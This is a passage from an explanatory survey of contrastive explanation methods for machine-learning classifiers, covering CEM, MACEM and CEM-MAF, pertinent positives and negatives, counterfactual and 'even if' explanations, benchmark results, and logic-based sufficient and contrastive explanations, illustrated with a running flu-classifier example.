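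Dhurandhar and colleagues chose the median because extreme values barely affect it. It is also correctly zero for features that are usually zero, whereas the mean would be slightly higher. For categories, they argue that the most common value is the least informative and that rare values are more likely to interest a reader. In health records, for instance, most people don't have cancer, so having it stands out. This argument is about what surprises people, but a classifier may depend heavily on a common value, as the flu classifier does on fever. On a ward where most patients have a fever, MACEM would treat the fever as absent.

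With base values b, original input x₀ and changed input x, the two searches have these limits for every feature i:

PP: |xᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ |x₀ᵢ − bᵢ|

PN: |xᵢ − bᵢ| ≥ |x₀ᵢ − bᵢ|

Each feature of a PP must be at least as close to its base value as in the original input, and each feature of a PN at least as far from it. The objective functions resemble those of CEM. The size penalties apply to the remaining difference from the base values (x − b) for a PP and to the change from the original (x − x₀) for a PN. An optional term replaces the autoencoder and favours inputs that are probable given the data, but Dhurandhar and colleagues switched it off in their experiments.

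These limits consider only distance from the median, not direction, which has odd consequences. Suppose the median income is 30,000 and a rejected applicant earns 25,000. A PN may lower the income further or raise it to 35,000 or more, but may not use any value in between. If the bank would have accepted the applicant at 32,000, MACEM can't report that, because 32,000 is closer to the median than 25,000. A PP may use any income from 25,000 to 35,000, so it can contain an income that the applicant doesn't have, whereas in CEM a PP could only weaken or remove something in the input.

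The paper's example comes from German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications with 20 features. A decision tree rejected one applicant. According to the PP, the tree would have rejected the application even if the applicant hadn't needed a co-applicant and had less credit card debt. According to the PN, it would have accepted the application with more money in the current account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants.

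Two of the three changes in the PN lower a value. They count as additions only because they move the applicant further from the typical values, so "what is absent" here means "what is unusual and not true of this person". The description of the PP also differs from the definition. It lists changes that would not have prevented the rejection, but explaining why the tree rejected the application requires the features that were enough to cause it.

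### Turning categories into numbers

CEM's solver moves each feature in small steps, which makes no sense for a category such as "renting" or "owning a home". MACEM's usual solution is a frequency map, which gives each category a number between 0 and 1 according to how rare it is:

r = (highest count − count of this category) / (highest count − 1)

In the paper's example, category A occurs 11 times, B 6 times and C once. A gets (11 − 11)/10 = 0, B gets (11 − 6)/10 = 0.5 and C gets (11 − 1)/10 = 1. The search treats the feature as an ordinary number, but rounds it to the nearest of these values before each query. Anything below 0.25 becomes A, anything from 0.25 to 0.75 becomes B, and anything higher becomes C. Dividing by the highest count minus 1 keeps categories of similar frequency close together. Two categories with counts of 11 and 10 get 0 and 0.1, whereas dividing by the difference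 between the highest and lowest counts would give them 0 and 1.

The map takes little computation, but it puts the categories in an order unrelated to their meaning. Categories with equal counts get the same number, so the search can't distinguish them. The limits on PPs and PNs also take on an unintended meaning, because a PN can only replace a category with one that is at least as rare. If an applicant has the rarest job in the data and would have received the loan with a common job, no PN can include the change to that job. A PP can only replace a category with a more common one, so it may put the applicant in category B when the true category is C and the base value is A.

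The alternative is simplex sampling, which doesn't rank the categories. It represents a feature with three categories as three probabilities, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The model accepts only one category per feature, so the method draws categories at random with these probabilities, queries the model for each draw and averages the results. The search can then shift probability gradually from one category to another. Dhurandhar and colleagues consider this approach better founded in theory, but it needs many more queries, and they used the frequency map in all their experiments.

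### Estimating gradients from queries

CEM reads the gradients directly from the neural network. MACEM has to estimate them by changing the input slightly and recording how much the output changes. It picks q random directions u₁ to u_q, each of length 1, and moves a small distance μ (mu) along each. For an input with d features, the standard estimate is

(d / q) × Σ [(f(x + μuⱼ) − f(x)) / μ] × uⱼ

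The fraction in brackets is the slope of f in direction uⱼ. Multiplying by uⱼ assigns that slope to the features that the direction involves, and d corrects for the fact that each direction captures only part of the gradient. (The formula in the paper divides by μ twice, apparently by mistake. With μ = 0.01, the result would be 100 times too large.)

For the flu classifier, the simplest directions change one symptom at a time. Raising sputum by 0.01 lowers the margin by 0.025, a slope of −2.5. The slopes for cough, fever and chills are 1, 2 and −1.5. With d and q both 4, the formula returns exactly these four slopes. Random directions mix the symptoms, so the estimate is right only on average and improves with more directions.

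Dhurandhar and colleagues used 50 directions per step for 100 steps, or about 5,000 queries per search. The main part of their error bound grows with (q + d)/q, where q is the number of directions and d is the number of features. This ratio is 1.4 for German Credit, which has 20 features, and about 98 for their dataset on the smell of molecules, which has 4,869. With that many features, 50 directions give a very noisy estimate.

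The bound also assumes that the model's output changes smoothly, but the experiments used decision trees and random forests. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. With a very small μ, almost every estimated slope would be zero, so the search would have no direction to follow. A larger μ smooths the jumps into slopes that the search can follow, but it reduces accuracy. The rounding in the frequency map causes the same problem, even for a neural network.

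### Adding attributes to an image

In CEM-MAF, their method for colour images, Luss and colleagues treat addition as giving the image more of a named attribute, such as glasses or a moustache, and no longer as a change in pixel values. The user supplies attribute functions g₁, g₂, …, each of which takes an image and returns a number that rises as its attribute becomes more present. A PN is then a realistic image, close to the original but in another class, that has gained attributes without losing any.

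Luss and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos with 40 labelled attributes. The classifier had eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not smiling. The attribute functions were 11 small neural networks that recognised features such as bangs, heavy makeup, high cheekbones, an oval face and four hair colours. They left out the attributes that define the classes, because pointing to a smile doesn't explain why the classifier labelled someone as smiling.

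The search doesn't change pixels directly. It uses a generative model, a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. For faces, this was a generator that had learned to produce realistic portraits. Small changes to the code produce small changes to the face, and every candidate is an image that the generator can produce. If x₀ is the original image with code z₀, and x is the new image with code z, the search minimizes

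γ Σ max(gᵢ(x₀) − gᵢ(x), 0) + β Σ |gᵢ(x)| − c · min(highest other score − score of the original class, κ) + η‖x₀ − x‖₂² + ν‖z₀ − z‖₂²

The first term penalises every attribute that becomes weaker and ignores those that become stronger. The second penalises the total amount of all attributes, to keep the additions few. The third rewards a change of class until another class leads by κ, as in CEM. The last two keep the new image close to the original in pixels and latent code.

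The first two terms offset each other when an attribute is removed. In the main settings, γ and β are both 100. If an attribute falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the first term adds 50 to the loss and the second subtracts 50, so there is no net penalty for the removal. Luss and colleagues also tried β = 0 for the faces, which restores the penalty on removals, but then nothing limits the number of additions. The method returns the class-changing candidate whose latent code is closest to the original's, which isn't necessarily the one with the fewest new attributes.

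CEM-MAF finds a PP by weighting the image's superpixels, which requires no generator. It searches for small weights between 0 and 1 that preserve the class, then adds superpixels one by one in order of weight until the classifier outputs the original class. The objective also penalises any attributes that masking adds to the image. The omitted superpixels must still have some colour, so the PP depends on a base value even though the PN no longer does.

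### What the attributes explain

Some of the resulting explanations are easy to follow. For the face of an older man who isn't smiling, the PN adds high cheekbones, which changes the class to "smiling". In a test on small images of clothes, the classifier outputs "trousers" because nothing joins the two legs. The PNs for these images are far more informative than the PPs, which keep a few scattered pixels.

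Other examples are less convincing. For a photo of a young, smiling man, the PN adds brown hair, makeup and bangs, and the new class is an old, smiling woman. When Luss and colleagues penalise the number of attributes for the same photo, the PN adds only one, and the new class is a young man who isn't smiling. The class used to explain the photo by contrast therefore depends on how the penalty is set.

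In another example, the PN turns a young woman into a young man by removing her bangs and giving her a single hair colour. Removing bangs breaks the rule that a PN may only add. Luss and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the method enforces the rule with a penalty, so the search can break it if that improves the rest of the objective enough. The single hair colour is also doubtful as an addition, because none of the 11 functions measures whether hair has only one colour. The woman has black hair with brown highlights, so the change is presumably the loss of the brown.

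The quality of an explanation also depends on the accuracy of the attribute functions. On 1,000 test images, the accuracy of the 11 networks ranged from 93.5% for grey hair to 63.7% for an oval face. For a yes-or-no question, 63.7% is not much better than guessing, and always answering "no" might do as well if oval faces are uncommon in the test images. Yet "oval face" appears in two of the five main examples, and in one of them it is the only reason given for why a woman is "young" and not "old".

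The skin-lesion images had no labelled attributes, so Luss and colleagues trained a generative model whose latent code separates different kinds of variation, then chose ten of its numbers that appeared to control size, roundness, darkness and the sharpness of the border. The classifier labels one lesion a melanoma because it isn't rounder; if it were, the label would be "nevus". This agrees with medical knowledge, since melanomas tend to be asymmetrical. The classifier would label a benign keratosis, a harmless rough patch, a melanoma if it were darker.

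For such attributes, someone has to decide which direction counts as adding. The explanations for the five main lesion images include both "rounder" and "more oval", and both "lighter" and "darker". If both directions can count as additions, the rule against removing things excludes little, and the PN is just a nearby image in another class.

### An independent test of CEM-MAF

Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) checked CEM-MAF's PNs against a known answer in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*. They generated images of artificial flowers from five numbers: petal length and width, sepal length and width, and colour. A simple rule based on these numbers determined the class, and a neural network learned to classify the images with 98.75% accuracy. A good explanation should therefore point to the features in the rule.

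For 50 test images, they turned each PN into a direction in latent space and measured how far they had to move along it to change the class. The average distance was 1.0 for CEM-MAF and 0.6 for their method, which looks for the nearest point where the class changes. They also compared the attributes in each explanation with those in the nearest part of the true rule, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. CEM-MAF scored 0.46 and their method 0.86. On 30 CelebA photos, with "smiling woman" as one class and everything else as the other, the distance was again longer for CEM-MAF, which also got the effect of the "male" attribute wrong.

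The comparison isn't entirely fair to CEM-MAF. Some flowers are outside the first class because their petals are too large, and they can enter it only if the petals shrink or the colour value falls. A method that should only add attributes can't make either change. But this explains only part of the poor result, and the error about "male" is hard to excuse because sex is half of the class definition.

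In any search through a generative model, converting an image into a latent code and back can itself change the class the classifier gives it. When Vlassopoulos and colleagues tested this without altering the codes, the class stayed the same for only 74% of the flowers. Changing how they trained the generative model raised this to 90%, and the figure for faces was 91%. They used only the images that kept their class, because about one image in ten would have changed class before the search added any attribute. Attributes can also overlap. If every man in the labelled photos has short hair and every woman has long hair, the function for "male" will partly measure hair length.

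### Letting the user choose the base values

Asking the user is the simplest way to avoid a bad default. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that the baseline for an attribution method can be any input that suits the user's purpose, as long as the user reads the result as an explanation of the difference between the baseline and the original input. It still recommends an all-black image for photos as the closest match to how people and models perceive images. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with Picard and colleagues' evidence that classifiers detect classes in blank images.

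The idea works well for PPs when the base values come from a typical member of the foil class. For example, the patient with a cough, a fever and sputum had neither a PP nor a PN. If the base values instead come from a typical flu patient, who has a cough and a fever, the blank input has the class "flu". The patient differs from this input only in having sputum, which is enough to change the class to "not flu". The PP is now "sputum", which is the answer a doctor would give. It is also contrastive in Lipton's sense, because it explains why this patient is classified as "not flu" while a typical flu patient is classified as "flu".

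This needs a user who knows the subject and has time to choose. Few people will do this for thousands of features. Subject knowledge can at least rule out impossible values. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which computes attribution scores for neural networks that model physical systems, advises against a baseline of zero for quantities such as density, which can't be zero, and recommends the mean. In its tests on two physical problems, the scores appeared about equally faithful with either baseline. But the tests compared each version with its own reference, so the result doesn't show that the two baselines gave the same explanation.

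### Using several base values

If no single value is right for an absent feature, a method can try many and combine the results. Attribution scores are numbers, so they can be averaged. A pertinent positive (PP) is a set of features, and there is no meaningful average of "fever" and "cough and fever". The PP search can instead fill the removed features with different values and count how often the classifier still predicts the same class.

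For the first flu patient, the PP was "fever" with everything else at zero. If each of the other three symptoms is independently present with probability one half, fever keeps the class "flu" in only three of the eight equally likely combinations. The class is no longer "flu" whenever sputum is present, or when chills are present without a cough. Fever is therefore a good PP for a reader who assumes that the other symptoms are absent, but a poor one for a reader who knows nothing about them.

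The values that replace removed features also have to make sense together. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025), which looks for sets of image features that are enough to keep a prediction, notes that drawing each replacement value independently can produce combinations that never occur in real data. The classifier's output on such a combination is weak evidence that the features left in place were sufficient.

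### Filling the gaps with a generative model

A generative model can fill a gap with something that matches the rest of the image. Picard and colleagues explain why this can fail, using the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a method removes the snow and uses a generative model to fill the gap, the model adds more snow to match the husky and the remaining snowy scene. The classifier still has the evidence it relied on, so the snow appears not to matter. For a PP, the corresponding risk is that the model reconstructs the object from the few patches that remain, and the classifier keeps its class because of what the model added.

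Picard and colleagues compared 11 simple fillers, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels, in tests on more than 20,000 explanations. They measured how well each filler removed information and how unusual the resulting images were for the classifier. The fillers that removed more information also produced more unusual images, and none did well on both measures.

They instead compute a blank image for each classifier by searching for one that brings all the activations just before the network's last layer to zero, so that the last layer receives no information. The resulting images looked very different for each of nine networks, which suggests that no single image is blank for all of them. The computed images balanced the two measures better than the simple fillers did. But the last layer also has a constant for each class, like the −1 in the flu classifier, and these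 constants still determine a class for the blank image. The method also needs access to the inside of the network, so it can't be used on models that users can only query. Picard and colleagues tested it on measures for attribution methods, not on PPs.

### Correcting the classifier's response to gaps

Masking can have serious effects in medicine. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant parts, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They found that masking generally pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when they avoided the central areas most likely to contain the tumour. With this classifier, a PP for "healthy" could be tiny or empty, while a PP for "tumor" might have to include large areas of normal tissue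 to prevent the gaps from changing the class.

Sridhar and colleagues keep the filler and correct the classifier's scores. They multiply the scores by a set of weights and add a constant for each class, choosing both so that predictions for masked inputs match those for the complete inputs as closely as possible. In tests on medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias more than retraining the classifier on masked inputs, even though retraining takes much more work. Replacing black filler with the average colour gave inconsistent results. On two of the tables, using a classifier with built-in support for missing values increased the bias.

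The correction takes little compute and needs only the classifier's scores, so it would be easy to add to a PP search. It would probably make the PPs for "tumor" smaller and those for "healthy" larger, which is what a doctor would want. But it is designed to make masked inputs keep their original class, which is what a PP search tests, so some sets of patches may pass only because of the correction. The resulting PP also explains the corrected classifier, while the hospital may still be using the original.

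## Counterfactuals, "even if" statements and adversarial examples

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the original, that receives a different prediction. This sounds much like a pertinent negative, and Artelt and Hammer argue that finding one is the same problem as finding the other. They define a PN as the solution to

minimise ‖δ‖₁ such that h(x₀ + δ) = y′

where h is the classifier and y′ is some class other than the original one. A counterfactual x′ is the solution to

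minimise θ(x₀, x′) such that h(x′) = y′

where θ measures the distance between two inputs. If x′ = x₀ + δ and θ is the sum of absolute changes, the second problem becomes the first. Any program that finds counterfactuals can then find PNs too.

The algebra works only because this definition omits CEM's rule that δ may only add. In the flu example, removing the patient's fever lowers the margin from 2 to 0, which changes the class to "not flu". "No fever" is therefore a counterfactual, but it can never be a PN.

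A counterfactual can remove things as well as add them, so the nearest one is never further away than the nearest PN and is often closer. If we measure the size of a change by its sum of squares, the smallest PN for the flu patient adds 0.59 sputum and 0.35 chills, and its size is 0.47. The smallest counterfactual, with a size of 0.30, adds 0.37 sputum and 0.22 chills but also lowers the fever by 0.30 and the cough by 0.15.

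Some inputs have a counterfactual but no PN. With zero as the base value, the patient with a cough, a fever and sputum had an empty contrastive explanation, but the counterfactual is "no sputum", which raises the margin from −0.5 to 2 and changes the class to "flu".

The restriction matters most to people who want a different decision. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan of $70,000 and tells the customer it would have approved $68,000. With a base value of zero, CEM can't suggest the smaller loan because it is a reduction. MACEM can't suggest it either if the median loan is smaller still, say $40,000, because $68,000 is closer to the median than $70,000 is.

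Artelt and Hammer's example is also a refused loan. The applicant repaid the last loan late, has a second credit card and earns less than the bank requires. The late repayment and the second card are the PP, and the missing income is the PN. Closing the second card might also have secured the loan, but because this removes a feature, only a counterfactual could include it.

There is still a reason not to let PNs remove features. If they could, the flu patient might receive "fever" as the PP and "no fever" as the PN, and would learn nothing about sputum. The rule suits a reader who wants to know what the decision was based on, but not one who wants to change the decision.

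### Who chooses the foil

In Artelt and Hammer's definition, y′ is a class chosen in advance, so a user can ask "why P rather than Q?" about any class Q, whereas in CEM the method determines the foil Q.

In the 2018 paper, Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a network to sort a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk. One medium-risk invoice was for goods on a list of risky commodities, from a vendor that was registered with the company but based in a high-risk country. The PP consisted of the registration and the risky goods. The PN was an entry on a list of forbidden parties, which would have made the invoice high risk. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that the search could have moved towards low risk instead, and they consider it a strength of CEM that it found the closer class.

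But a clerk who hopes to approve the invoice would rather know why it isn't low risk. One likely reason is that the vendor has no DUNS number, a standard identifier for businesses. Having a DUNS number was part of the PP for a low-risk invoice, and its absence was part of the PN for a high-risk invoice. The vendor's country may also be a reason, but a PN can't include removing it.

CEM would need only a small change to let the user choose the target class Q. The loss would compare the original class with Q instead of the highest-scoring alternative, and the search would accept only inputs for which Q has the highest score. The search would probably fail more often, since adding ink can hardly turn an 8 into a 1. Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, also warn that fixing the target class in advance can leave a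 search stuck.

Their own method for images, PIECE, has two rules for choosing the foil. If the network has misclassified the image, the foil is the correct class. Otherwise, it is the first new class that a search reaches as it moves away from the original class. The rule for mistakes makes sense because someone looking at an 8 that the network has labelled "3" almost certainly wants to know why it didn't output "8". But this rule works only when the correct answer is known, which it rarely is once a classifier is in use.

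### Pertinent positives as "even if" statements

If fever alone is enough for the class "flu", the classifier would output "flu" even if the patient had no cough. Such explanations are called semi-factuals. Like counterfactuals, they describe a changed input, but the prediction stays the same.

Semifactual ("even if") explanations have no agreed formal definition, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026). One of the versions it lists has the same form as a PP. The task is to decide whether some input keeps the class with at most k features switched on, each at its original value. In another version, the task is to find the largest change of any kind that keeps the class.

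Most methods try to change one feature as far as possible without changing the prediction. The flu patient, for example, would keep the class "flu" with a fever of 0.1 instead of 1, or with full chills as well as the cough and fever. A PP can't express the statement about chills, because it can only take away from what is present. The patient would learn from "even if you had had chills" that chills alone would not have changed the result, a fact missing from the contrastive explanation.

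Kenny and Keane say that CEM can't generate semi-factuals, and they leave it out of that part of their tests. One of their semi-factuals is a 9 with such an open loop that it looks more like a 4, but the network still classifies it as a 9. This shows how far the digit can change and still be classified as a 9. A pertinent positive for the same image would be a fragment of the 9, showing how little of the digit is enough for that classification.

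In *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, Kenny and Huang (2023) also warn against confusing sufficient features with semi-factuals. A list of sufficient features doesn't show which changes to the other features are worth telling someone about. If the sufficient features are also the only ones the person can change, there is no useful "even if" statement to make.

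### How "even if" statements affect people

Psychologists have found that "even if" and "if only" statements have opposite effects on how people judge causes. In their survey *"Even if" Explanations*, Aryal and Keane (2023) describe an experiment by McCloy and Byrne about a man who has an allergic reaction after choosing an ice-cream sundae. People saw his choice as more of a cause when they read that he would have been fine if only he had chosen something else, and as less of a cause when they read that he would have had the reaction even if he had chosen the banana split.

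A PP could have the same effect on readers. Someone who learns that the class would be "flu" even without the cough may conclude that the classifier ignores coughs. But if the same patient also had 0.5 sputum, the margin would be 0.75 with the cough and −0.25 without it, so the cough would decide the class.

The effect is more worrying when the decision is unwelcome. Artelt and Hammer's *Even if* (2022) gives the example of a bank that would still have rejected an applicant even if they had earned $500 more a month and had no second credit card. The paper warns that such a statement can give the impression that nothing would have changed the decision, so the applicant must accept it. MACEM's PP for the rejected applicant in the German Credit data was a statement of this kind, and only the PN showed that other improvements would have helped.

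Kenny and Huang avoid this problem by using semi-factuals for good news. A bank that has accepted a loan application could tell the customer that it would have done so even with half the down payment. In their user study, people whose loan had been accepted found such statements more useful than counterfactuals. Kenny and Huang also point out that banks have little reason to offer this information, since larger down payments reduce their risk.

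In their 2026 paper, Aryal and Keane add a reason to the "even if" statement. For example, a bank could tell a customer that it would have approved even $65,000 because of the customer's fair credit score. To find the reason, their method increases the loan in steps and picks the feature whose contribution to the acceptance grows most. Fifteen participants each compared explanations with and without the reason in 32 loan scenarios. They chose the version with the reason 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% for rejected ones.

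The added reason is much like a PP, which identifies the features that keep the decision the same while others change. This suggests that PPs would be more useful if they also listed the features they leave out, as in "flu, because of the fever, even without the cough". But the evidence is thin, because the study was small and a preference for the version with more information doesn't show that people understood the decision better.

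### The resemblance to adversarial attacks

CEM adapts adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to fool a classifier, usually with changes that people can't see. Its search for a PN has nearly the same objective as these attacks. Without the autoencoder term and the rule against removing things, CEM would look for any small change that leads to a different class, as many attacks do. Its search for a PP is less similar, because there it looks for a small part of the input that keeps the class.

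One objection to pertinent negatives (PNs) is that they may be meaningless noise. In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, a network misclassifies an 8 as a 3. A simple search for the smallest edit that changes the class to 8 finds one that a person can't see. This edit shows that the network is fragile, but not which missing feature led it to classify the 8 as a 3.

Allowing only additions still permits changes that no reader would recognise as a missing stroke. Suppose a linear classifier gives a digit a margin of 5, and 392 of the black pixels would each lower the margin by 0.1 at full brightness. Turning 50 of them white brings the margin to zero, and so does raising all 392 to about 13% brightness, which produces a faint grey haze. The sum of absolute changes is 50 in both cases, but the sum of squares is 50 for the white pixels and only 6.4 for the haze, so CEM's cost function is lower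 for the haze.

The network does react to the haze, so the haze is arguably a correct explanation, and it is useful to an engineer testing the network. But a PN is meant to complete the sentence "this is a 3 because … is absent", and a haze over half the image doesn't complete it in a way a person could use.

### Keeping the changed input realistic

CEM uses an autoencoder to address this objection. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) points out that the autoencoder learns from all classes together, so it can't measure whether the changed input resembles its new class.

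They illustrate this with a house that a model values at less than £500,000. Adding bedrooms on paper, with the same floor area, raises the valuation above that figure. The altered house is close to houses in general but unlike the expensive ones, which are also larger. Similarly, in one of their digit examples, CEM's loss function turns a 5 into an image that the network classifies as a 3, although it still looks like a 5 and the autoencoder reconstructs it as one.

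Van Looveren and Klaise therefore add a prototype, a typical example of the new class, for the search to move towards. They run the training examples through an encoder, the half of an autoencoder that compresses an input into a short list of numbers. The prototype of each class is the average of the K encoded examples nearest to the original input. The foil is the class with the nearest prototype, and the cost function gains the term

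θ‖ENC(x₀ + δ) − prototype‖₂²

where ENC is the encoder and θ is now a weight. If there is no encoder, the prototype can be a single training example near the original input, and the distance uses the features themselves.

For the flu patient, suppose the prototype for "not flu" is a patient with a cough and sputum but no fever or chills. If θ is 1 and the only other term is the sum of squared changes, the best result lies halfway between the two patients. It has a full cough, 0.5 fever and 0.5 sputum, and its margin is −0.25, so the class has changed. This result is more like a real type of patient than a patient with a full fever and some sputum would be, but it lowers the fever as well as adding sputum. Van Looveren and Klaise allow such removals, so their method produces counterfactuals, not PNs in CEM's sense.

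In this example, the prototype alone was enough to change the class. The same can happen with real classifiers, which saves a lot of computation when a model can only be queried and its gradient has to be estimated. Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time takes 28 × 28 × 2 = 1,568 queries per step for an MNIST image. If a prototype guides the search, the prediction loss can be dropped, and one query per step is enough to check whether the class has changed.

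Another solution is the one Artelt and Hammer used for PPs of digits, which requires the input to lie where examples are common. They describe the training data as a mixture of several bell-shaped clusters. The allowed region for one cluster is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + c ≤ t

where μ is the centre of the cluster, Σ describes its spread, c is a constant for that cluster and t sets how common the input must be. This is an oval region around the centre. The program solves the problem once for each cluster and keeps the best result. The same constraint came from earlier work on counterfactuals, and Artelt and Hammer recommend it for telling them apart from adversarial examples. Unless the clusters come only from the new class, however, it has the same gap as the autoencoder, and the house with too many bedrooms could pass.

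### Tests of realism on handwritten digits

Kenny and Keane compared CEM's PNs with the prototype method, a minimal-edit search and PIECE on 163 MNIST images, including all 41 that their network had misclassified. PIECE finds values just before the network's last layer that would be unusual for the foil class. It replaces the ones that count against that class with typical values, then uses a generative model to draw a matching image. The minimal-edit search uses the same generative model but stops as soon as the class changes.

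| Method | Images with no explanation found | Distance to nearest training image | Value as training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 25 | 0.99 | 43.9% |
| Prototypes | 20 | 1.02 | 34.8% |
| Minimal edit | 0 | 1.02 | 42.9% |
| PIECE | 0 | 0.41 | 69.3% |

The distance is between the network's internal representations of the images, and lower is better. For the last column, Kenny and Keane trained a simple classifier on only the generated images and compared its accuracy on real digits with that of a classifier trained on the original data.

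CEM found no PN for 15% of the images, whereas the 2018 paper reported that it was "100% effective". The prototype method failed slightly less often but scored worse than CEM on all five measures of realism, including one that Van Looveren and Klaise had proposed themselves. The results for the minimal-edit search show that a generative model isn't enough on its own either. PIECE did much better, although Kenny and Keane designed it and also chose the settings for the other methods.

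### A benchmark on tables

*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 counterfactual methods on tabular data, including CEM, which it tested with and without an autoencoder. The task was to change unfavourable predictions into favourable ones. The Adult dataset is used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and Give Me Some Credit is used to predict whether borrowers will get into financial difficulty. The table shows the averages for a small neural network. DiCE looks for several different counterfactuals at once, and Growing Spheres tries random inputs at increasing distances from the original.

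| Data and method | Unnecessary changes | Changes to fixed features | Neighbours with the new class | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, CEM | 3.96 | 0.66 | 26% | 1.10 |
| Adult, CEM with autoencoder | 9.68 | 1.82 | 12% | 0.93 |
| Adult, DiCE | 0.53 | 0.17 | 71% | 0.13 |
| Adult, Growing Spheres | 3.77 | 0.09 | 30% | 0.01 |
| Credit, CEM | 5.46 | 0.65 | 95% | 0.97 |
| Credit, CEM with autoencoder | 8.40 | 0.66 | 100% | 0.87 |
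| Credit, DiCE | 0.58 | 0.27 | 90% | 0.28 |
| Credit, Growing Spheres | 6.64 | 0.17 | 40% | 0.01 |

All four methods changed the prediction every time. Among the methods that treat features as independent, CEM made the smallest total change. But it spread this change over many features, and about four to five of its changes per person were unnecessary. Pawelczyk and colleagues counted these by reversing individual changes and checking whether the new prediction stayed the same.

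This count can miss some unnecessary changes. The flu patient's PN of 0.60 sputum and 0.34 chills has none by this measure, because reversing either change restores "flu". Yet 0.80 sputum alone would have been enough to change the prediction.

The autoencoder made the explanations longer on both datasets, and on Adult it also made them less typical of the new class for this network. In the credit data, 93% of the borrowers belong to the favourable class, which makes the high percentages of neighbours less impressive.

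CEM has no way to hold a feature fixed. In the credit data, the only feature meant to stay fixed was age, so a figure of 0.65 means CEM changed the person's age in about two out of three explanations. Such a change is useless as advice but may be valuable as an explanation, because a borrower or regulator would want to know that a different age would have changed the decision.

### What the law asks for

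People in Europe have some legal claim to such explanations. Artelt and Hammer refer to a "right to an explanation" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but note that it is unclear what form an explanation should take. Artelt and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. Kenny and Keane cite the argument that counterfactuals comply with the GDPR. That argument doesn't automatically extend to PNs, which can't show a refused applicant that borrowing less would help and may contrast the decision with an even worse one.

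A legal duty to report the smallest change that would have altered a decision would also be hard to fulfil. Artelt and colleagues review the mathematical results and find that computing this change is computationally hard for combinations of several models and for most single models. The main exceptions are decision trees and similar diagrams, and classifiers whose output can only move in one direction as a feature increases. For other models, a company could usually offer a small change that works, but could not promise that it was the smallest.

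## What "sufficient" and "necessary" guarantee

Fever, the flu patient's PP, is enough for the class "flu" when the other symptoms are absent, but it doesn't guarantee that class for everyone with a fever. If fever stays at 1 and the other three symptoms can take any value from 0 to 1, the margin can fall to −1 + 2 − 2.5 − 1.5 = −3.

### Two meanings of "sufficient"

A guarantee of that kind requires an abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. Let x₀ be the original input, h the classifier, b the base values and S a set of features. In the weaker sense, S is sufficient if

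h(x) = h(x₀) for the one input x that equals x₀ on S and b everywhere else

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, call this a baseline sufficient reason. A PP is a smallest set of this kind, if each feature is either kept or switched off. In the stronger sense, which Marques-Silva (2022) sets out in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, S is sufficient if

∀x: (xᵢ = x₀ᵢ for every i in S) → h(x) = h(x₀)

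The second condition requires every input that agrees with the original on S to get the same class, while the first concerns only a single input.

To find the flu patient's abductive explanations, we can work out how much each symptom could reduce the margin of 2 if it were free to vary. Losing the cough would reduce it by 1, losing the fever by 2, full sputum by 2.5, and full chills by 1.5. The class is guaranteed not to change only if the total possible reduction from the free symptoms is less than 2.

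| Free to vary | Lowest possible margin | Is "flu" guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cough | 1 | yes |
| Chills | 0.5 | yes |
| Fever | 0 | no |
| Sputum | −0.5 | no |
| Cough and chills | −0.5 | no |
| Cough, sputum and chills | −3 | no |

Either the cough or the chills can be free, but not both at once, so there are two abductive explanations: {fever, no sputum, no chills} and {fever, no sputum, cough}.

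An abductive explanation can include both present and absent features in the same set. It needs no base values, because an absence, such as zero sputum, is a feature value like any other. One of Marques-Silva's examples is a list of rules that decides whether an animal is a dolphin. For an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5, the abductive explanation is that it has no gills and a length of 5.

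CEM also reports an absence, but the PP and PN together still don't guarantee the class. In their medical example, Dhurandhar and colleagues describe the PPs and PNs together as "in some sense sufficient" for an accurate diagnosis. The flu classifier's contrastive explanation is that fever is present and sputum is absent. A patient with fever and chills but no cough or sputum fits that explanation, yet the margin is −0.5, so the classifier outputs "not flu". The explanation guarantees "flu" only if the patient also has a cough or has no chills.

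### Which features can change the class

A logical contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if they alone are free to vary. The condition is

∃x: (xᵢ = x₀ᵢ for every i not in S) and h(x) ≠ h(x₀)

or, in words, at least one input differs from the original only on S and gets another class. The table above already contains the flu patient's three: {sputum}, {fever} and {cough, chills}. Losing the cough leaves a margin of 1 and adding full chills leaves 0.5, but the two changes together bring it to −0.5.

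The PN is the closest thing to this in CEM. If every feature is either present or absent, the PNs are exactly the logical contrastive explanations that contain only absent features. For the flu patient, the only PN is {sputum}. The set {fever} is excluded because it requires removing a feature, and {cough, chills} is excluded because it requires removing one feature and adding another.

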